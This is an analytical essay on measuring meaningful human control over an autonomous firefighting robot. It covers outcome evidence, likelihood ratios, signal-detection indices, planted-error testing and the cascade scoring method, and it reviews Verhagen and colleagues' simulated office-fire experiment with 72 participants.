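The team's decisions at the 20 fires are direct evidence of whether it met the requirement to evacuate first. They provide little evidence about the other requirements, most of which an engineer could check without a fire by inspecting the software, pressing the override button on a test bench or questioning the operator. A team could evacuate first every time even if its override button did not work. Outcomes can therefore help verify, in the engineering sense, that a team follows a guideline, but they cannot verify control by themselves.

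A robot could even meet all four requirements without being under meaningful human control, because the brigade may have left something out. Engineers would check for this through validation, which NASA defines as showing that a product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Electropedia, an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, has a term that is closer than validation to what the expert meant by evaluation. Its 2001 entry for *conformity evaluation* describes a systematic examination of the *extent* to which something fulfils its requirements. That covers how much control there was, but not why there was that much.

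### How outcomes could verify what they cannot determine

The expert who drew the distinction said that outcomes alone cannot determine whether control is present, but also that they can verify its presence. These claims contradict each other if "verify" means "prove", as it does for engineers.

Verhagen and colleagues do not resolve the contradiction, and they use "verify" inconsistently. They first say that verifying whether a robot meets the requirement of control depends on being able to measure control. When they report the results, they say outcomes can verify control without revealing its level. They then propose an "evaluation method that can verify" whether the way the robot divides decisions ensures control, using outcomes, interviews and tests of the operator's awareness. Verhagen later describes the same method as a way to assess whether control is present. If outcomes were enough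 to establish that, the interviews and tests would be needed only to find out how much control there was.

The researchers also say that their use of outcomes corresponds to that of van der Waa and colleagues, who treat compliance with ethical guidelines as a measurable component of meaningful human control. But a component of control is different from a sign of it. A high temperature is part of having a fever, while a flushed face is only a sign of one and can also come from running. A team that complies already has some of what control consists of if compliance is a component, but may have none if compliance is only a sign. The expert who spoke of indirect evidence was treating compliance as a sign, and the example of the robot that evacuates first out of habit suggests that this is right, at least for the operator's control.

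If "verifying" means only checking whether what happened is consistent with the guidelines and with the claim that control was present, the expert can say without contradiction that outcomes alone do not determine whether there was control. This is an interpretation, since the expert's exact words are missing, but it fits the remarks about guidelines and indirect evidence.

### Whether a team can fail the check

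Consistency checks are often better at ruling out a hypothesis than at confirming it. For example, being abroad on the night of a burglary clears a suspect, but being in town does not prove guilt. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to how political scientists infer causes from the details of a case, calls this a *hoop test*. Failing the test eliminates a hypothesis, while passing leaves it possible but unconfirmed. Guidelines may seem to work in the same way, so that a breach rules out control and compliance leaves the matter open.

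Compliance leaves open whether a team was under control. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, explain why in a discussion of computer models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites. Someone might say, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding them at home with the paper does not show that it is raining, since they may have chosen to work despite the sunshine. Concluding that it is raining would be a mistake called affirming the consequent. It is the same mistake to reason that a team under control would evacuate first, that this team evacuated first, and that it was therefore under control.

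Oreskes and colleagues add that two errors can cancel each other out, so that a faulty model appears correct. The same can happen in a team. Suppose the robot always underestimates the speed of the smoke, so it proposes to put the fire out first, and the operator distrusts robots and reverses every proposal without weighing it. At the 20 fires in the example, this team would follow the guideline perfectly despite both errors.

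The other half of the idea, that a breach rules out control, is wrong because control does not guarantee compliance. An operator in control can make mistakes, and can also depart from a guideline for a good reason. For instance, the fire may lie between the victims and the only exit, so that the robot has to put it out before anyone can leave. Oreskes and colleagues add a similar exception to their own example, in which it rains but the person is out because their mother has died, so the original statement was incomplete rather than false.

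A breach shows that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. The sensors may have failed, the log may be inaccurate, the guideline may not have suited the fire, or the operator may not have been in control. Two of the experts wanted researchers to state their assumptions openly. That advice is useful here because a brigade that has written down its assumptions can check the sensors and the log before drawing any conclusion about the operator.

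Following or breaking a guideline is therefore usually weaker evidence than a hoop test would provide. Collier uses the term *straw in the wind* for evidence like this, which neither confirms nor rules out a hypothesis. Compliance makes it somewhat more plausible that the team was under control, and a breach makes it somewhat less so.

A more specific claim can be tested more strictly. Collier stresses that the same evidence can be a different kind of test depending on how the investigator formulates the hypothesis. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the operator can reverse any allocation before the robot acts on it. If the operator once presses the button in time and the robot carries on regardless, the claim is false, provided the log is accurate, but even a thousand obeyed commands would not prove it true. If the robot is supposed to hand over every decision that scores above 3.5, keeping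 one that scores 4.55 shows that it does not. These failures remove something the operator needs for meaningful control, so they are more serious than a breach of the guideline on evacuation, though they do not prove that nobody had such control.

In engineering, verification means showing that a system complies with a stated requirement under stated conditions. A brigade can therefore truthfully report that it verified compliance with the evacuation guideline in 19 of 20 simulated fires. Oreskes and colleagues use a stricter standard. They conclude that nobody can ever verify a model of a natural system, because such a system is always open to influences that the model omits. One could object that this standard is impossible to meet, since it would prevent anyone from verifying anything about a robot in a burning building.

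It would be misleading for the brigade to report, from the same evidence, that it had verified meaningful human control. Oreskes and colleagues warn that the affirmative word "verify" encourages people to claim a positive result, and they recommend neutral descriptions of how well results fit. Following this advice, the brigade would state how many decisions followed the guideline and in what kinds of fire, and call this indirect evidence of control, as the expert who had first objected to outcomes did.

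## What one situation shows, and what repeated trials add

Two of the five experts warned that a single situation can mislead, but they expected that enough situations would give a good picture. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting outcomes over several simulations. Simple probability suggests that the experts were right about single situations, but that the number of situations matters less than what happens in them.

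### What one rescue or one death is worth

A hypothetical robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision in 5 percent of situations. An operator in control takes back 80 percent of those decisions, while an operator without control takes back 10 percent. Somebody dies if the operator doesn't take the decision back, and everyone survives in every other case. The numbers are illustrative, and since control is a matter of degree, the two operators represent two points on a scale.

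With control, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the probability of a good one is 0.99. Without control, these probabilities are 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and 0.955. A good outcome is very likely even without control because the robot is usually right.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation supports the claim that the operator was in control. It is the probability of the observation if the operator was in control, divided by its probability if the operator was not. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, while ratios far above or below 1 are strong evidence for or against control. Multiplying the earlier odds of control by the ratio gives the new odds. One good outcome has a ratio of 1.04 here, so it moves even odds to 1.04 to 1, or about a 51 percent probability of control.

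| Observation | Probability with control | Probability without control | Likelihood ratio | Belief in control, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 0.99 | 0.955 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Bad outcome | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Bad outcome, if 30% of situations end badly whatever anyone does | 0.307 | 0.332 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Hit, when the robot has erred | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| Miss, when the robot has erred | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |

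A single rescue provides almost no evidence of control. A single death is much stronger evidence against it, and it would take about 42 good outcomes to offset one death. But one death need not be decisive. If tests of the operator's understanding had already made the brigade 90 percent confident of control, one death would lower its confidence to 67 percent.

The death is such strong evidence against control only because the example leaves out bad luck. Suppose that in 30 percent of situations somebody dies whatever the team does, perhaps because the roof falls in. A bad outcome then has a probability of 0.307 with control and 0.332 without it. The ratio of these probabilities rises to 0.93, and two good outcomes are enough to offset one death, because most deaths would now happen with or without control.

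An investigation can help show how much of an outcome was due to luck. If the brigade finds that the robot kept a decision it should have handed over and the operator did not step in, the ratio returns to 0.22. If it finds that the roof would have killed the victim anyway, the death should not change the brigade's view of the operator.

The example also overstates how strongly a good outcome counts as evidence, because it assumes that every miss kills somebody. A robot that wrongly keeps a decision may still decide well. If only one miss in four led to a death, and luck played no part, the ratio for a good outcome would fall from 1.04 to 1.01.

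### Why the robot's mistakes are worth more than its successes

The two operators get different results only when the robot is wrong, so looking only at those situations is much more informative. In them, a good outcome is eight times as likely with the operator who is in control as with the other. One such outcome raises the probability that an operator is in control from 50 to 89 percent, which would take about 58 good outcomes in a row if all situations were counted.

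The same difference appears in the number of observations a brigade needs to tell the two operators apart, if it accepts being wrong about one time in twenty. If it counts deaths and 30 percent of situations end badly by luck, it needs nearly 4,000 situations. Without that bad luck, it needs about 200. If it instead records whether the operator catches each robot error, four errors are enough, provided it classes anyone who catches at least two as in control. Four errors would turn up in about 80 ordinary situations, or someone could deliberately insert them into a single training session.

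The experts' "enough situations" could therefore mean four situations or four thousand. A brigade that knows only how many fires ended well needs a number closer to four thousand.

### Causes that repetition does not remove

Multiplying likelihood ratios across situations is valid only if the outcomes are independent once we know whether the operator is in control. Repetition then averages out accidents such as a falling roof, but not a cause that is the same in every trial.

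The robot's own reliability is one such cause. With the robot that errs in 5 percent of situations, 100 good outcomes in a row have a combined ratio of about 37, which raises belief in control from 50 to 97 percent. If the robot instead errs once in a thousand situations, the same 100 good outcomes raise belief only to 52 percent, because an operator without control would very probably have achieved them too. Good outcomes are therefore weaker evidence of control when the robot is more reliable. A brigade that did not know how often its robot erred might easily credit the operators for outcomes that were due to the robot's reliability.

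Easy trials have a similar effect, even when the robot makes mistakes. Suppose every error is so obvious that an operator in control catches 99 percent of them and one without control catches 90 percent. The ratio for a hit is then 1.1, and it takes about 22 such hits to provide as much evidence as one hit in the original example. A test with many trials may therefore provide very little evidence if everyone scores well.

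The robot and the operator can also fail for the same reason. If both rely on a smoke sensor that reads too low, the robot will keep decisions that it should hand over, and the operator will see nothing wrong. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes correlated errors like these as the most dangerous kind in systems that combine people and AI, and gives the example of people who defer uncritically to wrong outputs. Simulations that always give the operator correct readings won't uncover this problem, however many are run, so the brigade would have to simulate faulty readings as well as different fires.

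### Whether only the hit rate matters

If robot errors are the situations to study, the brigade still has to decide what to count in them. Besides the hit rate, which is hits / (hits + misses), Verhagen and colleagues offered the experts a second measure:

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Two experts considered the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary unimportant for meaningful human control. One argued that it makes little difference if an operator steps in when the robot is "kind of okay", but that it matters if the operator stays out when the robot is wrong. The researchers did not settle on one view. Their proposed scoring method uses both this share and the hit rate to judge how well the operator can interact with the robot, but they mention only the hit rate in their plan for the following experiment.

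An operator who takes back every decision has a perfect hit rate. The experts could reply that this operator has plenty of control, since a human makes every sensitive decision. That is fair if the operator also weighs each decision, but then the brigade has returned to something like remote steering, with the workload that autonomy was supposed to reduce. The other expert set a similar condition, describing an operator who intervenes so as to "keep awareness and keep responsibility", but the hit rate doesn't measure whether an operator meets it.

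The ratio of 8 for a hit depends on the assumption that an operator without control rarely intervenes. If operators without control instead press the button 80 percent of the time, whatever the robot is doing, a hit is equally likely with or without control. The ratio is then 1, and a hit is not evidence for or against control.

The true discovery rate exposes indiscriminate intervention. If the robot keeps 100 decisions and is wrong about five, an operator who takes back all of them has five hits and 95 false alarms, a true discovery rate of 5 percent. But the rate also depends heavily on how often the robot errs. Suppose an operator catches 80 percent of errors and intervenes needlessly in 10 percent of the other cases. About 30 percent of this operator's interventions are necessary if the robot makes five errors in 100 decisions, and 89 percent are if it makes 50. The operator behaves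 the same way in both cases, so a low true discovery rate may only mean that the robot makes few errors.

### Separating skill from readiness to intervene

Signal detection theory avoids this problem by pairing the hit rate with the *false alarm rate*, which is false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. This is the share of the robot's rightly kept decisions that the operator took back anyway. The two rates combine into a sensitivity index:

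*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. *d′* can distinguish between operators who have the same hit rate. An operator with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 has a *d′* of about 2.1. An operator with 0.8 on both has a *d′* of zero, because they intervene just as often when the robot is right as when it is wrong.

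The formula gives no finite score for an operator who catches every error, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the index to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a standard correction that adds one half to each count, so that the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) / (errors + 1). With ten errors and ten correct decisions, the operator who always intervenes then correctly gets a *d′* of zero. But with five errors and 95 correct decisions, the same operator scores about −1.2, which wrongly suggests performance worse than chance. The negative score results purely from the unequal numbers of errors and correct decisions, which is a good reason to pool several tests, as the paper advises.

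A person's readiness to intervene is separate from their sensitivity. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff have lost practice at checking because an automated tool did it for them. When the tool fails, the staff catch 21.5 percent of errors at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 50.6 percent if they accept a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Their sensitivity (*d′*) is about 0.86 in both cases, so they catch more than twice as many errors without getting better at telling errors from correct work. Similarly, two designs can lead people who work with AI recommendations to equal accuracy while changing how much evidence they require before they act (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026).

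None of this means that frequent false alarms are foolish. In the standard theory, the best moment to intervene depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. The operator should step in once the evidence is at least *β* times as likely under an error as under a correct decision, where

*β* = (probability that the robot is right / probability that it is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

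and each cost is measured against getting that case right. For the robot that errs in 5 percent of situations, the first fraction is 19. If a miss were only as costly as a false alarm, the operator should intervene only on evidence that strongly suggests an error. If a miss were 190 times as costly, *β* would be 0.1, and the operator should step in even when the evidence points somewhat towards the robot's being right. At a fire, a false alarm may cost a few seconds of attention and a miss may cost a life. The two experts were therefore right that false alarms matter less to the victims. They matter more to an inspector, who cannot interpret the hit rate without them.

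A high *d′* shows that the operator can tell when the robot is wrong, but it doesn't prove control either, because someone can do this well and still misunderstand their own responsibility.

The index also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the evidence available to an operator varies as much when the robot is wrong as when it is right. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this assumption by telling 31 airport security officers either to decide as usual or to report suspicious bags more readily. The officers' *d′* fell when they reported more readily, although a valid measure of skill should have stayed the same. A likely reason is that some forbidden objects are much harder to see than others, and robot errors presumably also vary in how hard they are to detect.

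Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second index as well, *d*ₐ, which gives less weight to the false alarm rate:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false alarm rate)]

They suggest setting *s* to 0.5 for X-ray screening. That value would detect blind button-pressing poorly, since the operator with 0.8 on both rates would score about 0.5 instead of zero. A brigade would do best to publish the hit rate and the false alarm rate alongside any index.

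### How many errors are enough

Suppose an operator catches eight of ten robot errors. The observed hit rate is 0.8, but the operator's long-run rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty for a proportion, is

[*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

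| Hits | Observed hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.21 to 1.0 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.72 to 1.0 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.8 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

Four errors were enough to tell the two operators apart earlier, while ten errors now leave a range from about a half to more than nine tenths for the share of errors an operator catches. These results are consistent because telling two very different operators apart takes fewer errors than estimating one operator's catch rate. Catching eight errors in ten is over 800,000 times as likely for someone who catches 80 percent on average as for someone who catches 10 percent, but only about seven times as likely as for someone who catches half. A handful of errors can therefore show that an operator is not simply letting the robot act unchecked, but it takes many more to find out *how much* control the operator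 has, which was the experts' main concern.

These intervals also assume that every result is independent, which is untrue if several come from the same person. If a brigade tests ten operators on ten errors each, it has 100 results, but some operators may be attentive throughout and others hardly at all. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of results per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same person. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 100 results provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. For conclusions about operators in general, it is better to test more people than the same people for longer.

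### Planting errors on purpose

Collecting errors from a reliable robot is slow. If it errs in one situation in twenty, ten errors take about 200 situations to collect, and if it errs in one in a thousand, they take about 10,000. A brigade can avoid the wait by deliberately making the robot err in a simulation. The more autonomous robot in the simulated office fire in effect made such an error whenever it kept a sensitive decision for itself.

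Regulators may come to expect something similar. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the operator is trained. Or researchers can have people monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect problematic outputs, step in when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. The checklist is easy to use, but oversight that does not work may pass it. The experiment tests whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, and its results may not hold in another setting or after a software update.

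Airports already plant errors routinely. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage, and officers who catch too few of them must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, 34 percent looked artificial in some respect or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes will have a high hit rate whether or not they are good at spotting real weapons. An operator could similarly learn that the robot announces planted errors in slightly odd wording, or always makes them in the last office.

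The kind of error matters as much as its realism. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in the work of an AI coding agent and had 36 people supervise it. The participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when nothing signalled the defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. If a brigade planted only errors that trigger an on-screen warning, it would measure how well operators respond to warnings but learn little about whether they notice a robot's plausible errors when no warning appears.

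People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when a hundredth did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, who missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent.

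The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. This would more plausibly have made them less careful, yet all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. A firefighter who catches nearly every planted error in a busy simulation may likewise catch far fewer in months of supervising a robot that is almost always right. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that supervision can be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander.

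Planting errors can also change the ability it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T among many Ls. Adding extra Ts, and revealing each one afterwards, made the students better at finding the original rare ones. A further experiment used two targets, and the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Operators who train on a robot that often misjudges smoke may therefore become good at catching smoke errors but remain as likely as before to overlook a misjudged injury.

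This is useful for training, and airports can keep planting threats during normal work because a picture of a gun is harmless. A fire brigade can't let its robot make a wrong decision at a real fire to see whether the operator notices. It could have the robot announce a wrong decision that the software would never carry out, but this would distract the operator during an emergency. Simulations are safer, but the brigade has to trade realism against time. If half of the robot's decisions are wrong, an operator encounters ten errors in 20 decisions, but errors this frequent inflate the hit rate. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 1,000 decisions to encounter ten errors.

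## Scoring control and finding the reasons behind outcomes: simulated firefighting

A brigade that plants errors in a simulation can measure how often its operator steps in when the robot is wrong, but not why the operator sometimes fails to do so. Verhagen and colleagues consulted five experts, who all thought that the reason matters a great deal when an operator fails to notice that a decision is sensitive.

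### Three ways to miss the same decision

Suppose the robot keeps a decision that scores 4.55 for moral sensitivity, and three operators in separate simulations let it do so. The log records one miss for each operator, though the reasons differ. The overloaded operator realises that the decision is sensitive but runs out of time while handling other messages. The uninformed operator can't realise this because the robot never sent the smoke reading. The inexperienced operator has the reading on the screen but doesn't know what fast smoke means for people in the building.

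| Why the operator missed the decision | Verdict on control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | All five experts: control is lacking | Have the robot send fewer messages |
| No means of noticing | One expert: there is no meaningful human control | Change what the robot displays |
| Little experience | Most experts: control is low when operators do not notice | Train the operator |

The experts judged control under overload unfavourably, even though the overloaded operator understood the situation best, because the operator had a limited ability to act on that understanding. One expert said that a person needs to be able to intervene in time and properly, and another said that this operator's capacity was lower than their responsibility. The theory of control supports this judgement, because a robot cannot respond to reasons that do not reach it.

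Blame also changes when the operator is uninformed. One expert said that such an operator should not be held responsible, and asked whether responsibility then passes to the designer or to nobody. Designers can hardly leave that question open, because it is up to them to fix the problem. Verhagen and colleagues do not spell out the fix, but it follows that designers should give operators the information they lack.

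The inexperienced operator has a working override and the authority to use it. One expert said that the robot is therefore, strictly speaking, under human control, though not necessarily under *meaningful* human control. Another pointed out that two things had gone wrong, since the robot's design had also failed to identify the situation correctly. The researchers themselves singled out inexperience as a cause and recommended training to address it.

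A brigade that knew only the hit rate might send all three operators for retraining, which would help only one of them. It might also tell the manufacturer to cut the number of messages, which would relieve the overloaded operator but could leave others without a reading they need. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend asking operators after each simulation about their misses and how to prevent them.

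### The cascade approach

A manufacturer comparing two robots needs to know how much control each one allows, as well as what went wrong. For this, Verhagen and colleagues adapted the *cascade approach*, a method of scoring traceability that engineers and philosophers in Delft devised for automated cars. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, broke automated driving down into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that manufacturers and licensing authorities could trace the chain of control through them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains the scoring. An assessor gives a mark from zero to five for each of four aspects:

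1. how far anyone or anything exerts operational control, such as steering and braking
2. how involved a human is
3. how well that person can understand and use the system
4. how well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it

If several people are concerned, the assessor scores each of them and keeps the highest mark for each aspect. The marks then pass down the cascade. An aspect's *critical score* is its own mark or the critical score of the aspect before it, whichever is lower:

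critical score = min(own mark, previous critical score)

The final score for traceability is the critical score of the last aspect. In the worked example, a car that can drive itself or hand over to its driver gets 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 each for the driver's understanding of the system and of their own responsibility. Its final score is 2 out of 5.

The average would have been 3.25, which is too high for a car whose driver barely understands it. The minimum fits the theory better because the aspects are more like necessary conditions than scores to be added up. A driver who doesn't understand the car cannot make up for it by being very involved.

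Keeping the highest mark for each aspect is harder to defend. Suppose a robot's programmer gets 5 for understanding the robot and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while its operator gets 1 and 5. The highest mark for each aspect is 5, so the robot could get a perfect final score. But the tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and neither person does. An assessor could avoid this mistake by finding each person's lowest mark and then taking the highest of those marks, which gives a score of 1. The problem doesn't arise if the assessor scores only the operator, but several of the experts wanted to consider the designer too.

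### Adding tests, hits and interviews

The original marks depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues proposed combining them with measurements from simulations to make the score less subjective.

| Aspect | What the 2024 proposal would use |
|---|---|
| Operational control | A mark based on the planned division of labour, and the operator's own rating of the control they had |
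| Involvement | A mark based on the operator's expected role, and questions about the fire |
| Understanding of and interaction with the robot | Questions about the robot; the hit rate and true discovery rate |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | An interview, and the share of outcomes that comply with ethical guidelines |

The questions measure *situation awareness*: noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. An established technique is to pause the simulation at random moments and question the operator. The researchers must decide beforehand what an operator needs to know, and the score is the share of correct answers. In the experiment that followed, for example, operators had to say how many victims the team had rescued so far, and what to decide on finding three mildly injured victims when smoke is spreading fast and nobody has located the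 source. Other questions covered when the robot keeps a decision for itself and what it would do next.

The proposed score depends partly on outcomes, so we should expect it to agree with them to some extent. The operator's hits count towards the third aspect, and the team's compliance with guidelines counts towards the fourth. The questionnaire on experienced control, which provides the operator's own rating, also includes an item on whether their decisions mostly led to good and safe results.

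However, the minimum rule limits the effect of good outcomes, because good responses cannot raise the final score above that of the weakest aspect. The operator who takes back every decision unread still scores zero if they understand nothing about the robot. Bad responses can lower the score however well the operator understands the robot. This is reasonable for hits, because an operator who never catches an error has either not noticed any or not been able to act, and the experts thought that control was low or lacking in both cases.

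It is less reasonable for compliance with guidelines, because an operator may break a guideline out of a sense of responsibility. Under the proposal, this operator would then get a lower score for understanding their moral responsibility, unless an interviewer discovered the reason and corrected the score.

### Two operators and the case against a pass mark

Verhagen and colleagues illustrate the method with an overloaded operator whose critical scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced operator whose critical scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2. Verhagen later published the marks behind these scores in his dissertation.

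| | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control: human, robot | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| **Final score** | **0** | **2** |

For the overloaded operator, the third critical score is the lowest of 3, 4 and 0, which is 0. The fourth is then also 0, although this operator understands their responsibility well. For the inexperienced operator, the third critical score is the lowest of 3, 2 and 2, which is 2, and the fourth is also 2.

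The overloaded operator has less control, judging by the final scores. But if the manufacturer reduced the number of messages and the interaction mark rose from 0 to 4, this operator's final score would rise to 3. The inexperienced operator's score would stay at 2 until all three low marks improved. The researchers conclude that the overloaded operator's score is easier to raise.

That may be right, but the number of low marks is a poor guide to how hard the problems are to fix. One training course might raise all three of the inexperienced operator's marks, while removing messages might also remove information that the overloaded operator relies on.

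The example also supports the experts' refusal to set a pass mark. With a pass mark of 1, an inspector would accept the inexperienced operator and reject the overloaded one, who may need only one software change to reach the better score. With a pass mark of 3, the inspector would reject both, although they need different remedies. One expert objected that combining the critical scores into a final score loses information, and the others agreed that they would rather see all the critical scores. Verhagen and colleagues go further and recommend looking at the original marks, because the critical scores of 0 and 0 hide the overloaded operator's 4 for moral responsibility.

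An inspector who has to approve or reject a robot could set a separate minimum score for each aspect, though someone would still have to justify those minimums. Under the cascade's rule, requiring a final score of 3 means requiring at least 3 for every aspect. With separate minimums, the inspector could require a 4 for understanding the robot but only a 2 for operational control, which an autonomous robot is supposed to take over from the human anyway.

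### The experiment with 72 people

Verhagen and colleagues applied a version of the method in their simulated office fire. The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Each supervised two robots, Brutus and Titus, in separate tasks of at most 15 minutes. The building had 14 offices, and a clock counted down to its collapse. The robots differed only in their thresholds for handing over a decision, 3.5 and 5.0. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and robots and swapped the robots' names so that neither order nor names would bias the comparison.

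Every participant also received one of three kinds of explanation when a robot allocated a decision. The basic version described the situation and the options, identified who would decide, and gave the predicted moral sensitivity. A more technical version added a chart of how much each feature of the fire contributed to that prediction. The third instead added the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

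The researchers measured five things and rescaled each to run from zero to one:

- *a*, operational control, from the questionnaire on experienced control
- *b*, involvement, from questions about the fire
- *c*, understanding of the robot, from questions about its behaviour
- *d*, interaction with the robot, from the share of correct responses to its allocations
- *e*, understanding of moral responsibility, from two questions about how responsible the participants held themselves and the robot for bad results

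They then combined these measures by the minimum rule:

control score = min(min(min(*a*, *b*), min(*c*, *d*)), *e*)

The nesting follows the order of the cascade but does not affect the result, which is the lowest of the five numbers.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Victims rescued | 82–100% across both robots | 82–100% across both robots |
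| Average control score | 50.6% | 46.9% |
| Operational control was the weakest aspect | 26% of cases | 12% of cases |
| Interaction was the weakest aspect | 1% of cases | 19% of cases |

Neither the kind of explanation nor the robot's autonomy had a detectable effect on how many victims survived. The control scores were only moderate, and slightly but significantly lower with the more autonomous robot. Participants took back only about 27 percent of the sensitive decisions that this robot kept.

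Only 53 percent of the participants noticed a difference between the robots, even though one handed them almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Someone who doesn't notice who makes most of the decisions has missed something basic about how the team works.

The explanations affected what people did but not their scores. Participants took back more decisions when the robot described possible consequences, especially when the more autonomous robot kept decisions that scored above 4.1. With this explanation, interaction was the weakest aspect in only 4 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the technical explanation and 16 percent for the basic one. But operational control became the weakest aspect more often, in 24 percent of cases instead of about 17 percent. The researchers suggest that making more decisions put greater demands on people. If so, describing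 consequences improved interaction but weakened operational control. The final score does not show this, which supports the experts' advice to look at every aspect.

### What the control scores measured

The researchers had planned to use the hit rate for interaction, but in the experiment they used a broader measure, the share of correct responses. It counted taking back sensitive decisions as correct, and also leaving the robot alone when it was right to make the decision itself. This can change the scores a great deal. If the more autonomous robot allocates 20 decisions and wrongly keeps four, a participant who never touches a button has a hit rate of zero but has responded correctly to the other 16, or 80 percent.

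If the formula had included the hit rate, the average score for control over the more autonomous robot could not have been above about 27 percent, because a person's score can't be higher than their weakest aspect. The reported average was 46.9 percent, so describing control as "moderate" depends on whether the hit rate is counted.

The hit rate would not have worked for the less autonomous robot, which handed over everything above 3.5 and so never kept a decision that scored 4.2 or more. Its operators had nothing to miss, and their hit rate would have been zero divided by zero. With the broader measure, the same passive participant gets a perfect interaction score with this robot, so part of the difference between the two robots comes from the measure itself. That difference doesn't show that anybody supervised the cautious robot more attentively, though one could defend the measure by saying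 that this robot leaves less room for mistakes and that its designers deserve the credit.

Taking the lowest of several imperfect measurements also makes people look worse than they are. In each task, participants answered eight questions about the fire and eight about the robot. Someone who gets 75 percent of such questions right in the long run would average 75 percent on one eight-question test, but the lower of their scores on two such tests would average about 67 percent. If all five aspects were separate tests of this kind, the lowest score would average about 57 percent. Measurement error therefore probably explains some of the gap between the reported scores and 100 percent. This affects both robots, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison.

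Understanding of the robot was the weakest aspect most often, in 39 percent of cases. However, six of the eleven questions that the researchers list for it are about which victim the robot found in which office. Forgetting where an injured man was lying could matter at a real fire, but it is different from failing to understand what the robot can do. The tracing condition requires that understanding, and questions about when the robot makes a decision itself test it much more directly.

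### Why people left decisions to the robot

Verhagen and colleagues interviewed 22 of the participants about their behaviour. Most of those who had left decisions to the robot said they trusted it and considered it competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had received. The focus group had not discussed such trust as a cause of misses. Lack of information is unlikely to explain most misses, since the robot always displayed its prediction of moral sensitivity, although people cannot tell from a number alone when to step in.

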